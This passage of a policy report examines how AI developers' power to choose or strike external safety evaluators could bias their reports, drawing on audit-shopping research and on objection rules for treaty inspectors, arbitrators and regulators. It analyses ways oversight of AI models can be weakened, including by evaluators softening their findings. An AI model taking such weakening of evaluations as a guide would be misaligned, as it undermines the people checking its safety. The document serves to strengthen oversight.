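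The 29% figure is not an estimate for AI evaluators. Gujarat's plants chose their auditors freely and paid them, which gave them much more control than one or two objections would give a developer. Many auditors in Gujarat were apparently selling reports without taking all the measurements, and nobody has accused the main AI evaluators of that. However, an evaluator's judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer is much harder to check than a pollution reading, which is easy to take again.

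### Companies that change financial auditors

A company in financial trouble has good reason to avoid a strict auditor, who may issue a going-concern opinion. This is a warning that the company might not survive the near future, and it makes raising money harder. Choosing an auditor to avoid such an opinion is called opinion shopping.

The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) summarises a study by Jong-Hag Choi and three co-authors of about 3,560 distressed American companies over nine years. They estimated that 57% of the companies shopped for opinions. Of the shoppers, 16% received a going-concern opinion, compared with 28% of the other companies. Among 142 companies that went bankrupt, 45% of the shoppers had received a clean opinion beforehand, compared with 19% of the non-shoppers.

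Choi and his co-authors used a statistical model to predict whether keeping or replacing the auditor would give a company a better chance of avoiding a warning, and treated companies that made the advantageous choice as shoppers. They did not observe motives, and some of those companies may have had other reasons for their choice. The comparison among bankrupt companies is more persuasive because all of them did get into serious trouble.

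*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) estimates that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals in the United States between 1996 and 1998. Earlier American studies had concluded that opinion shopping did not work, because new auditors' first opinions were generally no better than their predecessors' last ones. Lennox argues that the relevant comparison is with the opinion the old auditor would have given if the company had kept it, and uses a method that allows for this. Suppose an evaluator writes a moderately critical report on one model, and the developer replaces her before releasing a riskier one. If her successor is also moderately critical, the two reports look alike, but she might have been much harsher about the second model. The dismissals motivated by opinion shopping came later in the reporting period than others, possibly because that left the new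 auditor less time to find problems. A developer that forces a late change of evaluator could gain the same advantage.

Companies may choose an auditor to avoid false alarms rather than to get lenient treatment. *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality* examines American companies that switched between offices of the same audit firm from 2000 to 2015. Those that obtained better opinions tended to choose offices that made few Type I errors (false alarms), and they had higher-quality earnings figures than other companies. A developer may likewise want to avoid an evaluator who mistakes harmless behaviour for a serious fault.

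### The missing measurement for AI

There seems to be no comparable measurement of bias among AI evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues list when, why and how independent evaluators can be swayed as a question for further research. The conditions that worried the Gujarat researchers are common. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), separate organisations paid by the audited party carry out most third-party audits of algorithms today. But this does not show how far those audits are wrong.

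Researchers could test for bias from the developer's choice by giving an evaluator chosen by the developer and one chosen by lottery the same access to the same version of a model, then comparing their reports. They would need many such pairs to separate the effect of the choice from ordinary differences between evaluators, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced only seven agreements in total. Until someone runs such a test, a simple theoretical model can at least show which features of an objection rule matter most.

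### A model of strikes

Suppose *n* qualified evaluators each have a strictness drawn uniformly at random between 0 (the mildest possible) and 1 (the strictest possible). The developer knows how they rank and uses peremptory objections, or strikes, to remove the *k* strictest. An authority then picks one of the remaining evaluators at random.

On average, *n* random values divide the range from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 equal gaps, so the mildest evaluator has an expected strictness of 1/(*n* + 1), the next 2/(*n* + 1), and so on. After the strikes, the evaluators ranked 1 to *n* − *k* remain, and their average rank is (*n* − *k* + 1)/2. The expected strictness of the one drawn is therefore:

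(*n* − *k* + 1) / (2(*n* + 1))

With ten evaluators and no strikes, this gives 11/22, or 0.50. Two strikes reduce it to 9/22, or 0.41. Nine strikes leave only the mildest evaluator, the same as if the developer chose freely, and reduce it to 2/22, or 0.09. With four evaluators and two strikes, it is 3/10, or 0.30.

| Qualified evaluators | No strikes | One strike | Two strikes | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
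| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

In a pool of *n* evaluators, each strike lowers the expected strictness by 1/(2(*n* + 1)). That is 0.10 in a pool of four but only about 0.02 in a pool of twenty, so the same number of strikes lowers strictness roughly four times as much in the smaller pool. The row for six is realistic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) named six private organisations that evaluate or red-team models: Apollo Research, Faculty, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, METR and VirtueAI. Others have since entered the field, but a task that needs very strong security or knowledge of biology may still have fewer than six candidates.

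If the developer can choose any evaluator, a larger pool makes the findings more biased, because the developer is more likely to find a very lenient one. Accounting research provides some support for this. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* reports that companies succeed in shopping for clean opinions on their internal controls primarily where the audit market is competitive. Training more evaluators would therefore make it safer to give developers a limited number of strikes, but it could make free choice riskier unless someone also enforced quality standards.

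Appointing a team reduces the harm. Suppose an evaluator's strictness is her chance of reporting a particular serious fault, and the team has three members who work independently. With no strikes, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them reports it. If the developer strikes two of five candidates, leaving only the three who will serve, the chance falls to 69%. If it strikes two of twenty, the chance falls only to 83%. In practice, the members' errors may coincide. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that decision-makers who share an AI model tend to make the same mistakes, so three evaluators who use one model to read thousands of transcripts may all miss the same fault.

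#### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that the developer knows exactly who is strict. If the developer guessed at random, its strikes would not change the expected strictness. With ten evaluators and two strikes, the true expected strictness therefore probably lies between 0.41 and 0.50. Developers can learn a good deal about how strict an established organisation is from its past reports, but less about a newcomer or an individual member of staff. A developer may also use its strikes on people it honestly considers a security risk, and those strikes need not affect strictness.

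Real evaluators' strictness may not be evenly spread either. If four evaluators have strictness 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, striking the last one lowers the average from 0.45 to 0.30, more than the model predicts. If all four are equally strict, strikes make no difference. Kalkar and colleagues give some reason to expect evaluators to hold similar views, since many share professional networks and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. In that case objections matter less, but a random draw is also less likely to produce a strict evaluator.

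Strictness is also different from accuracy. An evaluator who reports a fault in every AI system would score 1 for strictness but be of little use, and a developer that struck her off would improve the evaluation. The model therefore shows how strikes can tilt a report in the developer's favour, but not whether they make it less accurate.

In the model, only the developer can strike evaluators. If a public body could remove an equal number of the mildest evaluators, the expected strictness would return to 0.50. But this would quickly exhaust a small pool. With four evaluators, one strike on each side would leave two, and two strikes on each side would leave none.

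### Softening without an objection

An evaluator's strictness also depends on how she expects it to affect her organisation's future work with the developer. Suppose an invitation to evaluate the developer's next model is worth $1 million to her organisation, and she thinks a harsh report would lower the chance of getting one from 90% to 60%. She would then expect a harsh report to cost the organisation $300,000 on average, even if the developer has never objected to an evaluator.

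If every evaluator in a pool of ten softened her findings by 0.1 for this reason, the expected strictness would fall from 0.50 to about 0.40. That is slightly more than the effect of two strikes, but there would be no objections to record, so counting objections can badly understate a developer's influence.

The threat of strikes also gives each evaluator a reason to look milder than her colleagues, because a developer with two strikes will use them on the two evaluators it considers strictest. Two strikes would remove half the evaluators in a pool of four, but only one in ten in a pool of twenty.

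An evaluator can soften its findings without being dishonest, by stopping tests a little earlier or choosing the gentler of two fair words. Kalkar and colleagues point out that bias can affect which evidence experts pursue and how they present it, even without conscious intent. New evaluators may feel the most pressure. In the study summarised by the American Accounting Association, companies that shopped and switched auditors had more financial misstatements, while those that shopped but kept their auditor had no more than non-shoppers. The researchers suggest that a new auditor needs to keep the client long enough to recover its start-up costs. An AI evaluator that has just hired staff and improved its security for a first embedded project is in a similar position.

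Concern for reputation can counter this bias, because an evaluator that declares a model safe shortly before it causes serious harm may lose its donors and its readers' trust. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But concern for reputation only restrains an evaluator if outsiders eventually find out that it was wrong, and they rarely will if nobody else gets the same access.

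### Remedies

Random assignment is the most direct way to address selection bias, but it is harder to use for AI than for pollution audits because the authority must first find out who is competent and available. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a fund administrator assign evaluators according to their expertise, security and capacity, with rotation or competitive selection where several qualify. A developer could challenge an assignment only by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, probably in part because the fee was attractive, so better pay might also enlarge the pool of AI evaluators.

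Pooled funding removes an evaluator's dependence on one developer's money, which is a problem with Anthropic paying Accenture. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. They estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would choose and pay the evaluators. It needs to choose them as well as pay them because evaluators picked by developers would still have a reason to please those developers, as Duflo and colleagues observed of auditors and the plants they audited.

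Koivula and Tlaie describe a fund that industry would set up itself, so a developer that disliked the assignments could stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues want legislation to make the fees compulsory. They would also set aside part of the money for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto.

Rotation limits how long an evaluator can depend on one developer, but it may backfire if the developer picks the successor, because each change is another chance to look for someone lenient. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and most of its audits were still so unreliable that the regulator gave them little attention. Someone other than the developer should therefore assign each new evaluator. Terms should also be long enough for an evaluator to learn the developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest more than a year for complex audits. A single,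 non-renewable fixed term would give the evaluator less reason to please the developer as the term ends.

Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. If every evaluator gets the same access, fee and publication rights, a developer cannot offer better conditions to one it expects to be lenient. The developer can still choose that evaluator, so the terms should also require the developer to disclose whom it approached, rejected or dropped.

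Disclosure alone is a weak protection. Lennox found evidence of opinion shopping even though American companies already had to report changes of auditor promptly, along with recent disagreements. The later study by Choi and his co-authors found that opinion shopping fell sharply in 2004–2006, soon after a new national board began overseeing auditors, but then returned to its earlier level.

Review by a committee of the company's own board has a similar weakness. Lennox found that audit committees were more likely to disapprove of auditor dismissals motivated by opinion shopping, but that independent members were also more likely to leave committees that had disapproved. They may have resigned in protest or lost their seats. The same could happen on the OpenAI committee that Transluce can complain to.

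All these remedies would work better with an equivalent of Gujarat's backchecks. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding proficiency tests in evaluators' ordinary work. For example, an oversight body could have someone plant a known fault in a model and see which evaluators report it. It could also include models without the fault to see who raises false alarms. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so a good score would not prove that an evaluator could find everything. But the results would give the body a better basis for assigning work than a reputation for being strict or mild. Evaluators who overlooked a fault to please a developer would also risk losing future assignments.

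## How treaties, arbitration and regulators handle objections

Treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear material have let foreign inspectors into chemical plants and nuclear sites for decades, and they allow a state to reject a named inspector without giving a reason. Arbitration rules, British financial regulation and EU law on online platforms require the objecting party to give reasons, accept someone else's decision, or both. Admission rules for AI evaluators can borrow from all of these procedures, but some of the treaty rules depend on conditions that don't apply to AI developers and evaluators.

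### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of its member states. The inspectors belong to the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Nine paragraphs in Part II, Section A of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* govern which inspectors may work in which country.

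The Secretariat proposes the inspectors. Under paragraph 1, it sends every member state their names, nationalities and ranks, with a description of their qualifications and experience. Under paragraph 2, each state must acknowledge the list immediately and then has 30 days to reject anyone on it in writing, with or without giving a reason. If it does not object in that time, everyone on the list counts as designated.

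An inspector rejected by a state may not take part in verification anywhere under that state's jurisdiction but can still work in other countries. The Secretariat proposes more people as necessary, and under paragraph 8, replacements go through the same procedure as the original list.

Paragraph 4 lets a state object at any time to an inspector it has already accepted, again without giving a reason. The objection takes effect 30 days after the Secretariat receives it. Under paragraph 5, a state that has received notice of an inspection may not try to remove anyone named on the team for that inspection.

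Suppose a state objects on 1 March to an inspector who specialises in nerve agents. Her designation ends on 31 March. If the Secretariat gives notice on 10 March of an inspection with her on the team, she still takes part. The state can keep her away only from later inspections. Paragraph 32 requires the notice to include the inspectors' names, so without paragraph 5 the state could wait for the notice and then remove the inspector it fears most.

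Other deadlines in the Annex leave no time to dispute the choice of inspectors at that stage. The state must acknowledge the inspection notice within one hour and help the team reach the site within 12 hours of its arrival in the country. It must also issue visas valid for at least two years within 30 days of acknowledging the list of inspectors, so it cannot lawfully accept an inspector and then keep her out by delaying her visa.

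The Convention does not limit the number of objections, but paragraph 6 requires each state to accept enough inspectors to allow for their availability and rotation. If the OPCW's Director-General believes that refusals prevent this, or otherwise hamper the Secretariat's work, he must refer the matter to the Executive Council of 41 member states under paragraph 7. The second ground matters because a state could accept dozens of inspectors and still reject the only three who understand a particular production process.

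Paragraph 7 gives the Council no deadline and names no penalty. It also refers to the "non-acceptance of proposed inspectors" and does not mention objections to inspectors whom the state has already accepted. A state that accepted the whole list and later removed the specialists might argue that the Director-General had no duty to refer the matter, although its objections could hamper the Secretariat as much as an initial refusal.

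In the terms used for AI evaluators, these objections are peremptory and have no fixed limit, but they are restricted by their timing and by the possibility of review. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* has a separate section on choosing inspectors for challenge inspections, which one member state can request when it suspects another of a violation. That section excludes nationals of both the requesting state and the inspected state. This is a ban by nationality, but the treaty fixed it in advance and applied it to both sides.

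Under paragraph 46 of the Annex, inspectors may interview any staff at the facility, with representatives of the state present. The state can object that a question is irrelevant. If the head of the team insists that it is relevant, the team sends it to the state in writing for reply and may record any refusal in its report. Inspectors therefore choose whom to interview, whereas OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may discuss confidential matters with.

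### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, requires the Agency to "secure the consent of the State" to every inspector, so a state can refuse any inspector the Agency proposes.

Under paragraph 85, the IAEA's Director General gives the state each candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade in writing. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts the candidate, and the Director General may designate only those it has accepted. A state can therefore block a candidate by not replying, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention a failure to reply counts as acceptance. The IAEA addressed this weakness in its 1997 Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that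 states can choose to adopt. Under Article 11, an inspector is considered designated unless the state rejects her within three months.

A state may also object to an inspector it has already accepted. It need not give a reason, and the Agency must then propose somebody else. The objection takes effect without the 30-day wait in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the model agreement has no rule that stops a state from objecting to members of a team once it knows who is coming. For routine inspections, the Agency must name the inspectors at least 24 hours or a week beforehand, depending on the facility, so a state could in principle use that notice to remove one of them.

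The remedy for abuse is again political. If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General refers them to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, "with a view to appropriate action". Earlier IAEA rules on inspectors already included a 30-day reply period, a right to object at any time, an alternative candidate and possible referral to the Board.

The model agreement also reduces the need for objections. A state can ask the Agency to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, so the information never has to leave. The Agency must protect commercial and industrial secrets and may share what it learns only with its Board and with staff who need to know. Developers can use similar safeguards with evaluators, such as reading rooms and least-privilege rules.

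### Iran's removal of experienced inspectors

Iran's agreement follows the model. Article 9(a) of the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) contains the consent requirement, the right to object at any time and the referral to the Board. It does not limit the grounds on which Iran may object.

On 16 September 2023, Iran withdrew the designation of several IAEA inspectors, having removed another shortly before. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Rafael Grossi (2023) said they had unique knowledge of uranium enrichment and made up about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. He conceded that Iran's agreement with the Agency formally permitted the decision but condemned it as "disproportionate and unprecedented".

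Iran's explanations were mostly about the behaviour of Western governments rather than the conduct of individual inspectors. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Iran's foreign ministry called the decision retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. According to Dawn (2023), a diplomat in Vienna told reporters that Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors and that the team already had no American or British members. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) cites a press report in which Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said that the inspectors came from three European countries whose political behaviour had been harsh. The diplomat's and Eslami's accounts differ on the number of countries, but both describe exclusion by nationality.

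Davenport (2023) reports in *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* that Eslami also claimed the inspectors had "politically oriented agendas". This complaint was at least about the inspectors themselves, but under a rule that required reasons, Iran would have had to support it with evidence about each person. The complaint about their governments would have failed at once. The agreement required no reasons, so nobody had to examine either claim.

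#### The Agency's response

Grossi raised the matter with Eslami in Vienna on 25 September and wrote to him on 31 October, arguing that the withdrawals risked impeding inspections in the sense of Article 9(a)(iii), the provision on referral to the Board. Eslami replied on 15 November that Iran was within its rights and that this argument had no legal basis, but said he was looking for ways to address the request.

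Iran could argue that Article 9(a)(iii) did not apply, because it covers "repeated refusal" to accept inspectors and Iran had mostly withdrawn existing consent in a single decision. The Agency could answer that the effect on inspections was the same and that Iran had removed an inspector before. Article 22 provides for arbitration of disputes about the agreement's interpretation, so a tribunal could in principle have settled the question, but Iran could have kept the inspectors out until it ruled.

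The Board took no action at its November 2023 meeting. On 5 June 2024, almost nine months after the withdrawals, it called on Iran to reverse them, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). That same month, Eslami told Grossi that Iran's position would "remain as it is".

Attempts to replace the inspectors also failed. In November 2024, during Grossi's visit to Tehran, Iran preliminarily agreed to consider four additional experienced inspectors. The Board then passed another resolution on Iran's unresolved nuclear questions. The Agency proposed the four inspectors on 12 December, and Iran rejected them four days later, citing developments before the Board's session. By then the refusals had become part of a wider bargain, in which Iran could offer to accept inspectors or refuse them depending on how the Board treated it on other issues.

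Inspections nevertheless continued. Iran agreed in December 2024 to more frequent and intensive safeguards at its Fordow enrichment plant, and inspectors were still visiting the plant on 10 June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In September 2025 the Agency still had 122 inspectors designated for Iran. Iran would have satisfied a rule that only required a minimum number of inspectors, although it had removed much of the Agency's expertise in the technology that most worried the Agency. An admission rule for AI evaluators should therefore count the people who remain qualified for a given task, such as testing biological risks, rather than everyone on the list.

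Nobody outside the Agency can say whether the less experienced inspectors missed anything, and later events make it impossible to find out. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined the attacks. The Agency withdrew all its inspectors for safety reasons by the end of the month, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran later notified the Agency that it considered a 9 September agreement on resuming safeguards terminated. In June 2026, Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (2026) reported that the Agency still lacked the access it needed to verify Iran's nuclear material. The war and the new law caused that loss of access, not the objections of 2023.

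### Iraq's ban on American inspectors

Iraq tried to bar weapons inspectors by nationality in 1997 and met a very different reaction. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council had set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had accepted the inspections as a condition of the ceasefire, and the Council's resolutions gave it no right to choose the inspectors.

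On 29 October 1997, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told the UN Security Council that Iraq would no longer accept Americans on the inspection teams. Iraq complained that they served American policy and spied for Washington. The Council condemned the decision on 12 November in Resolution 1137, which also restricted foreign travel by Iraqi officials who obstructed inspections. Iraq ordered the Americans out the next day.

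UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, withdrew most of the staff rather than continue with inspectors of other nationalities, and left only a small group in Baghdad. Russia then negotiated with Iraq, which agreed on 20 November to let everyone back, including the Americans. The ban had lasted just over three weeks.

Butler's response prevented Iraq from getting an inspection on its own terms, but it also left hardly any inspections for about a week. It worked because the Security Council backed him and Iraq faced sanctions and the threat of force. But in January 1998 Iraq obstructed a team led by an American, Scott Ritter, and complained that it contained too many Americans and Britons. Iraq ended its cooperation later that year. UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and never went back.

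Iraq's suspicion turned out to have some basis. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Many of UNSCOM's experts were on loan from governments, which gave those governments an opportunity to use its work for spying. In December 1999, Security Council Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose staff would be international civil servants, who may not take instructions from any government. Americans could still serve, because the Council had addressed the conflict of interest by changing whom the inspectors worked for, without restricting their nationality.

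An evaluation organisation can likewise require part-time staff to give up their other jobs during the evaluation, so the developer has no reason to exclude everyone who has ever worked for a competitor.

### Challenging an arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which one or more arbitrators decide a dispute. The widely used rules of the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) require a party who challenges an arbitrator to give reasons, and a neutral authority decides the challenge. Of all the procedures here, these rules therefore come closest to a complete objection for cause.

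Article 11 requires anyone approached about serving as an arbitrator to disclose anything likely to raise "justifiable doubts" about their impartiality or independence, and to keep doing so throughout the case. Article 12 lets either party challenge an arbitrator over such doubts. A party may challenge an arbitrator it appointed only for reasons it learned of after the appointment.

Article 13 sets the timetable:

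1. The challenging party has 15 days to give notice, counted from when it learned of the appointment or of the circumstances it complains about. The notice must state its reasons and go to the other parties and all the arbitrators.
2. The other parties have a chance to agree to the challenge, and the arbitrator can step down. Neither step counts as an admission that the challenge was justified.
3. If neither happens within 15 days of the notice, the challenging party may pursue the matter. It must ask the appointing authority for a decision within 30 days of the notice.

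The parties can agree on an appointing authority in advance. If they don't, the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration designates one at a party's request. A party therefore cannot prevent a decision by refusing to agree on who should make it.

When a challenge succeeds, the parties normally appoint a replacement the same way they appointed the original arbitrator. A party might abuse this by appointing one unsuitable person after another, so Article 14 allows the appointing authority, in exceptional circumstances, to take away that party's right to choose the substitute.

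The 15-day limit also stops a party from saving an objection for later. For example, if a developer learns in the second week of an evaluation that its evaluator once advised a rival, it must object before it knows what she will conclude. Without the limit, it could wait for her draft findings and object only if it disliked them.

The test of justifiable doubts is objective, since it depends on the circumstances and not on whether the party trusts the arbitrator. The International Bar Association's guidelines on conflicts of interest sort examples of ties into red, orange and green lists. The red list contains serious conflicts, some of which the parties cannot waive. The orange list contains ties that an arbitrator must disclose, many only if they arose in the past three years, and the green list contains ties she need not disclose. A similar catalogue for AI evaluators would save deciders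 from judging every consultancy from scratch, and candidates could check it before they applied.

Evaluators need to be secure as well as impartial. A fair researcher who has twice lost a laptop full of confidential files would survive a challenge under Article 12. An AI rule therefore also needs to allow objections based on poor security, and the people who decide them need to understand security.

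#### Strikes with a backstop

The UNCITRAL rules also let parties object without giving reasons when an appointing authority chooses a sole arbitrator. Article 8 normally requires the authority to send both parties an identical list of at least three names. Each party has 15 days to delete the names it objects to and rank the rest. The authority then appoints someone whom both parties left on the list, following their order of preference. If no such person remains, it appoints an arbitrator at its own discretion.

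Each party may delete any number of names, but neither can block the appointment. A party that deletes every name only gives up its influence over who serves. Peremptory objections can therefore be safe even when their number is unlimited.

The procedure still has a drawback when few people are qualified. If an authority lists the only four evaluators it knows of and the developer deletes them all, the authority must either find a fifth or appoint someone the developer rejected. The rule would have to say that the authority may appoint a rejected evaluator, since otherwise it could not appoint anyone if it failed to find a fifth.

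### Skilled-person reviews in British finance

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, require a firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. For instance, an accountancy firm might examine whether a bank's controls against money laundering work.

The FCA may order the firm to appoint the skilled person, whom the FCA must have nominated or approved, or it may make the appointment itself. The firm pays for the review in both cases. If the firm makes the appointment, it can suggest somebody, and under the FCA's handbook the regulator may offer a shortlist. The firm can explain why it thinks a candidate is unsuitable, but the statute gives it no fixed period for objecting and no separate appeal against the FCA's choice.

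In effect, the regulator holds the approval right. The handbook lists what the FCA considers when using it, including the candidate's skills, her ability to finish on time, whether her existing commercial relationship with the firm is too close for an objective opinion, and whether the review would require her to judge the quality of her own earlier work. Under this rule, an evaluator with Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic would have to satisfy someone other than its client that it could be objective.

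The firm's contract with the skilled person must allow her to report matters of concern to the FCA, so the firm cannot use a confidentiality clause to stop her. The firm must also give her all reasonable assistance, which means it cannot accept her appointment and then withhold documents she needs.

A legislature that wanted developers to keep some choice could let them propose the evaluator they considered most competent and least likely to leak, and let a public body refuse candidates who were too close to the developer. This would protect less well against lenient reports than random assignment would, because the developer would still propose the names and sign the contract. It would also require a regulator with enough staff and expertise to recognize when a candidate was convenient for the developer rather than good.

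### Data requests under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data held by very large online platforms and search engines to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. The platform has no say over who the researchers are. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base, checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. It then sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.

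Under Article 40(5), the platform has 15 days to ask for an amendment, and it may do so only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data or that providing access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets.

Article 40(6) requires the platform to propose at least one alternative sufficient for the research, so a refusal alone is not a valid request for amendment. The platform might offer access in a secure room instead of a download, or a different set of data that answers the same question. The Coordinator has another 15 days to decide, and if it amends the request, it sets a new period for compliance.

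The duty to propose alternatives makes a bare claim of secrecy much less useful. It also brings out information about which safe alternatives the platform's systems allow, which outsiders rarely know. Kalkar and colleagues borrowed this duty for disputes between developers and verification organisations.

A rule on named evaluators could adopt the requirement to propose an alternative, with one change. The developer should have to propose a safeguard rather than another person, because proposing a person would give it a chance to select its own evaluator every time it objected. The safeguard could be company equipment, a narrower set of documents or a cooling-off period. A developer that proposed none would have to explain why no safeguard would be enough. If the decider still excluded the candidate, the appointing body would find the replacement.

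Article 40 also protects the researcher. Only the Coordinator can end her access for failing to meet the conditions, and it must first let her respond to its findings. Under the chemical weapons and nuclear treaties, a state can remove an inspector without a hearing. An inspector employed by an international organisation can still work in another country, but an unexplained rejection may do lasting damage to the reputation of a researcher in a small field.

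### What carries over to AI developers

The table sets the procedures side by side.

| Procedure | Who proposes | Time to object | Reasons | Effect of objecting | Replacement | Remedy for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspectors | Technical Secretariat | 30 days from acknowledging the list; later at any time | Optional | Rejection bars the inspector; later objections take 30 days and do not affect an announced inspection | Secretariat proposes others | Referral to the Executive Council |
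| Nuclear inspectors, INFCIRC/153 | IAEA Director General | 30 days to reply; later at any time | None needed | Bars the inspector without a waiting period | Agency proposes others, whom the state may also refuse | Referral to the Board of Governors |
| Arbitrators, UNCITRAL rules | Parties or appointing authority | 15 days from learning of the appointment or the problem | Justifiable doubts about impartiality or independence | None until the arbitrator steps down, the parties agree or the authority rules | Usually by the original method | Authority decides, and may take over the choice of substitute |
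| Skilled persons, section 166 | Firm or FCA | No fixed period | A firm would need to persuade the FCA | None unless the FCA agrees | FCA nominates, approves or appoints | FCA can make the appointment itself |
| Platform data, Digital Services Act | Coordinator, for vetted researchers | 15 days | Two permitted reasons, with an alternative | Coordinator reviews the request; the researcher stays | None; only the access changes | Coordinator decides within 15 days |

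The case for letting states object without giving reasons rests on sovereignty. A state decides which foreign officials may enter its territory, and few states would have joined a treaty that took this power away entirely. A developer has no comparable claim against its own government, which can require a company to admit an inspector just as the FCA can impose a skilled person on a bank. A legislature therefore doesn't need to follow the treaties in allowing unlimited objections without reasons.

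Under a voluntary contract, the developer's position looks more like a state's, since evaluators cannot enter without its consent. It is stronger in one respect, because a developer that dislikes its evaluator can let the contract run out, while a state that obstructs inspectors breaks a treaty and may face resolutions, sanctions or worse. Evaluators negotiating such contracts may have to let developers make some objections without giving reasons. They can still ask for the limits that states accepted, above all the one in paragraph 5 of the chemical weapons annex. Once the evaluator has named a team for a particular evaluation, the developer should not be able to remove anyone from it except for a newly discovered reason.

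The size of a treaty inspectorate is harder to reproduce for AI evaluation. Iran could remove several inspectors and leave the IAEA with enough others to keep visiting its plants. METR has six people embedded at Anthropic, and no international secretariat has a hundred colleagues ready to replace them. The treaties can allow generous objection rights partly because an international organisation pays for a large staff, trains it and keeps it available between inspections. Until AI evaluation has a similar organisation, an objection without reasons disrupts an evaluation far more than it disrupts a treaty inspection.

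A standing list would help even before the pool grows. Both treaties settle most objections when an inspector joins the list, possibly years before any visit. A 30-day objection period is too long when an evaluator has two weeks to test a model, but reasonable for a list that developers review once or twice a year. Before an evaluation, developers would then need to raise only what had changed since their last review. In evaluations under Article 92 of the AI Act, by contrast, developers can formally object only after an expert has been appointed. On a standing list, silence should count as acceptance, as it does for chemical weapons inspectors.

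No contract between a developer and an evaluator is backed by a body like the Executive Council or the Board of Governors. The Iranian case suggests that the lack of a political board is little loss, since the Board took almost nine months to ask for the inspectors' return and never got it. The appointing authority in arbitration is a better pattern for a dispute that has to end before a model's release. It is a single office, identified before any dispute arises, that can decide on an objection to one person and fill the seat if a party abuses its rights.

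Where no outside body has that power, evaluators have only the two responses that Butler and Grossi used. They can refuse to go ahead without the excluded colleague, or continue with a weaker team and say so publicly. Refusal worked briefly in Iraq because banning inspectors could lead to penalties against the government. A developer that is free to release its model without any evaluation may be glad to see the evaluators leave, so in most voluntary programmes it is more realistic to continue with the weaker team. Evaluators then need a contract that lets them disclose the objection and explain what the missing person would have examined.

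## Blanket bans compared with case-by-case objections

Blanket bans on whole classes of people can prevent many disputes over individual evaluators. If the rules bar anyone who owns shares in the developer, nobody has to hold a hearing on whether a particular shareholder is honest. But a ban also excludes people who would have done the job well, and few people are qualified to evaluate AI systems.

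### Three rules called bans

People use the word "ban" for three very different kinds of rule. Conflict-of-interest rules exclude anyone with a defined tie, such as shares in the company being evaluated, and apply to every developer. Group exclusions keep people out because of their nationality, employer or published views, as Iraq did when it barred American weapons inspectors. Finally, a developer can refuse all outside testing, and can do so without announcing it, through its terms of service.

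An evaluator who owns shares in the developer stands to lose money if her report lowers the share price, so a conflict-of-interest rule addresses a motive that every shareholder has. Excluding people for their nationality or for writing a critical article relies on a guess, because these facts show very little about what someone would do with access. A refusal of outside testing applies to every evaluator, so a procedure for objecting to particular evaluators cannot correct it.

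### Refusals of outside testing and the safe harbour

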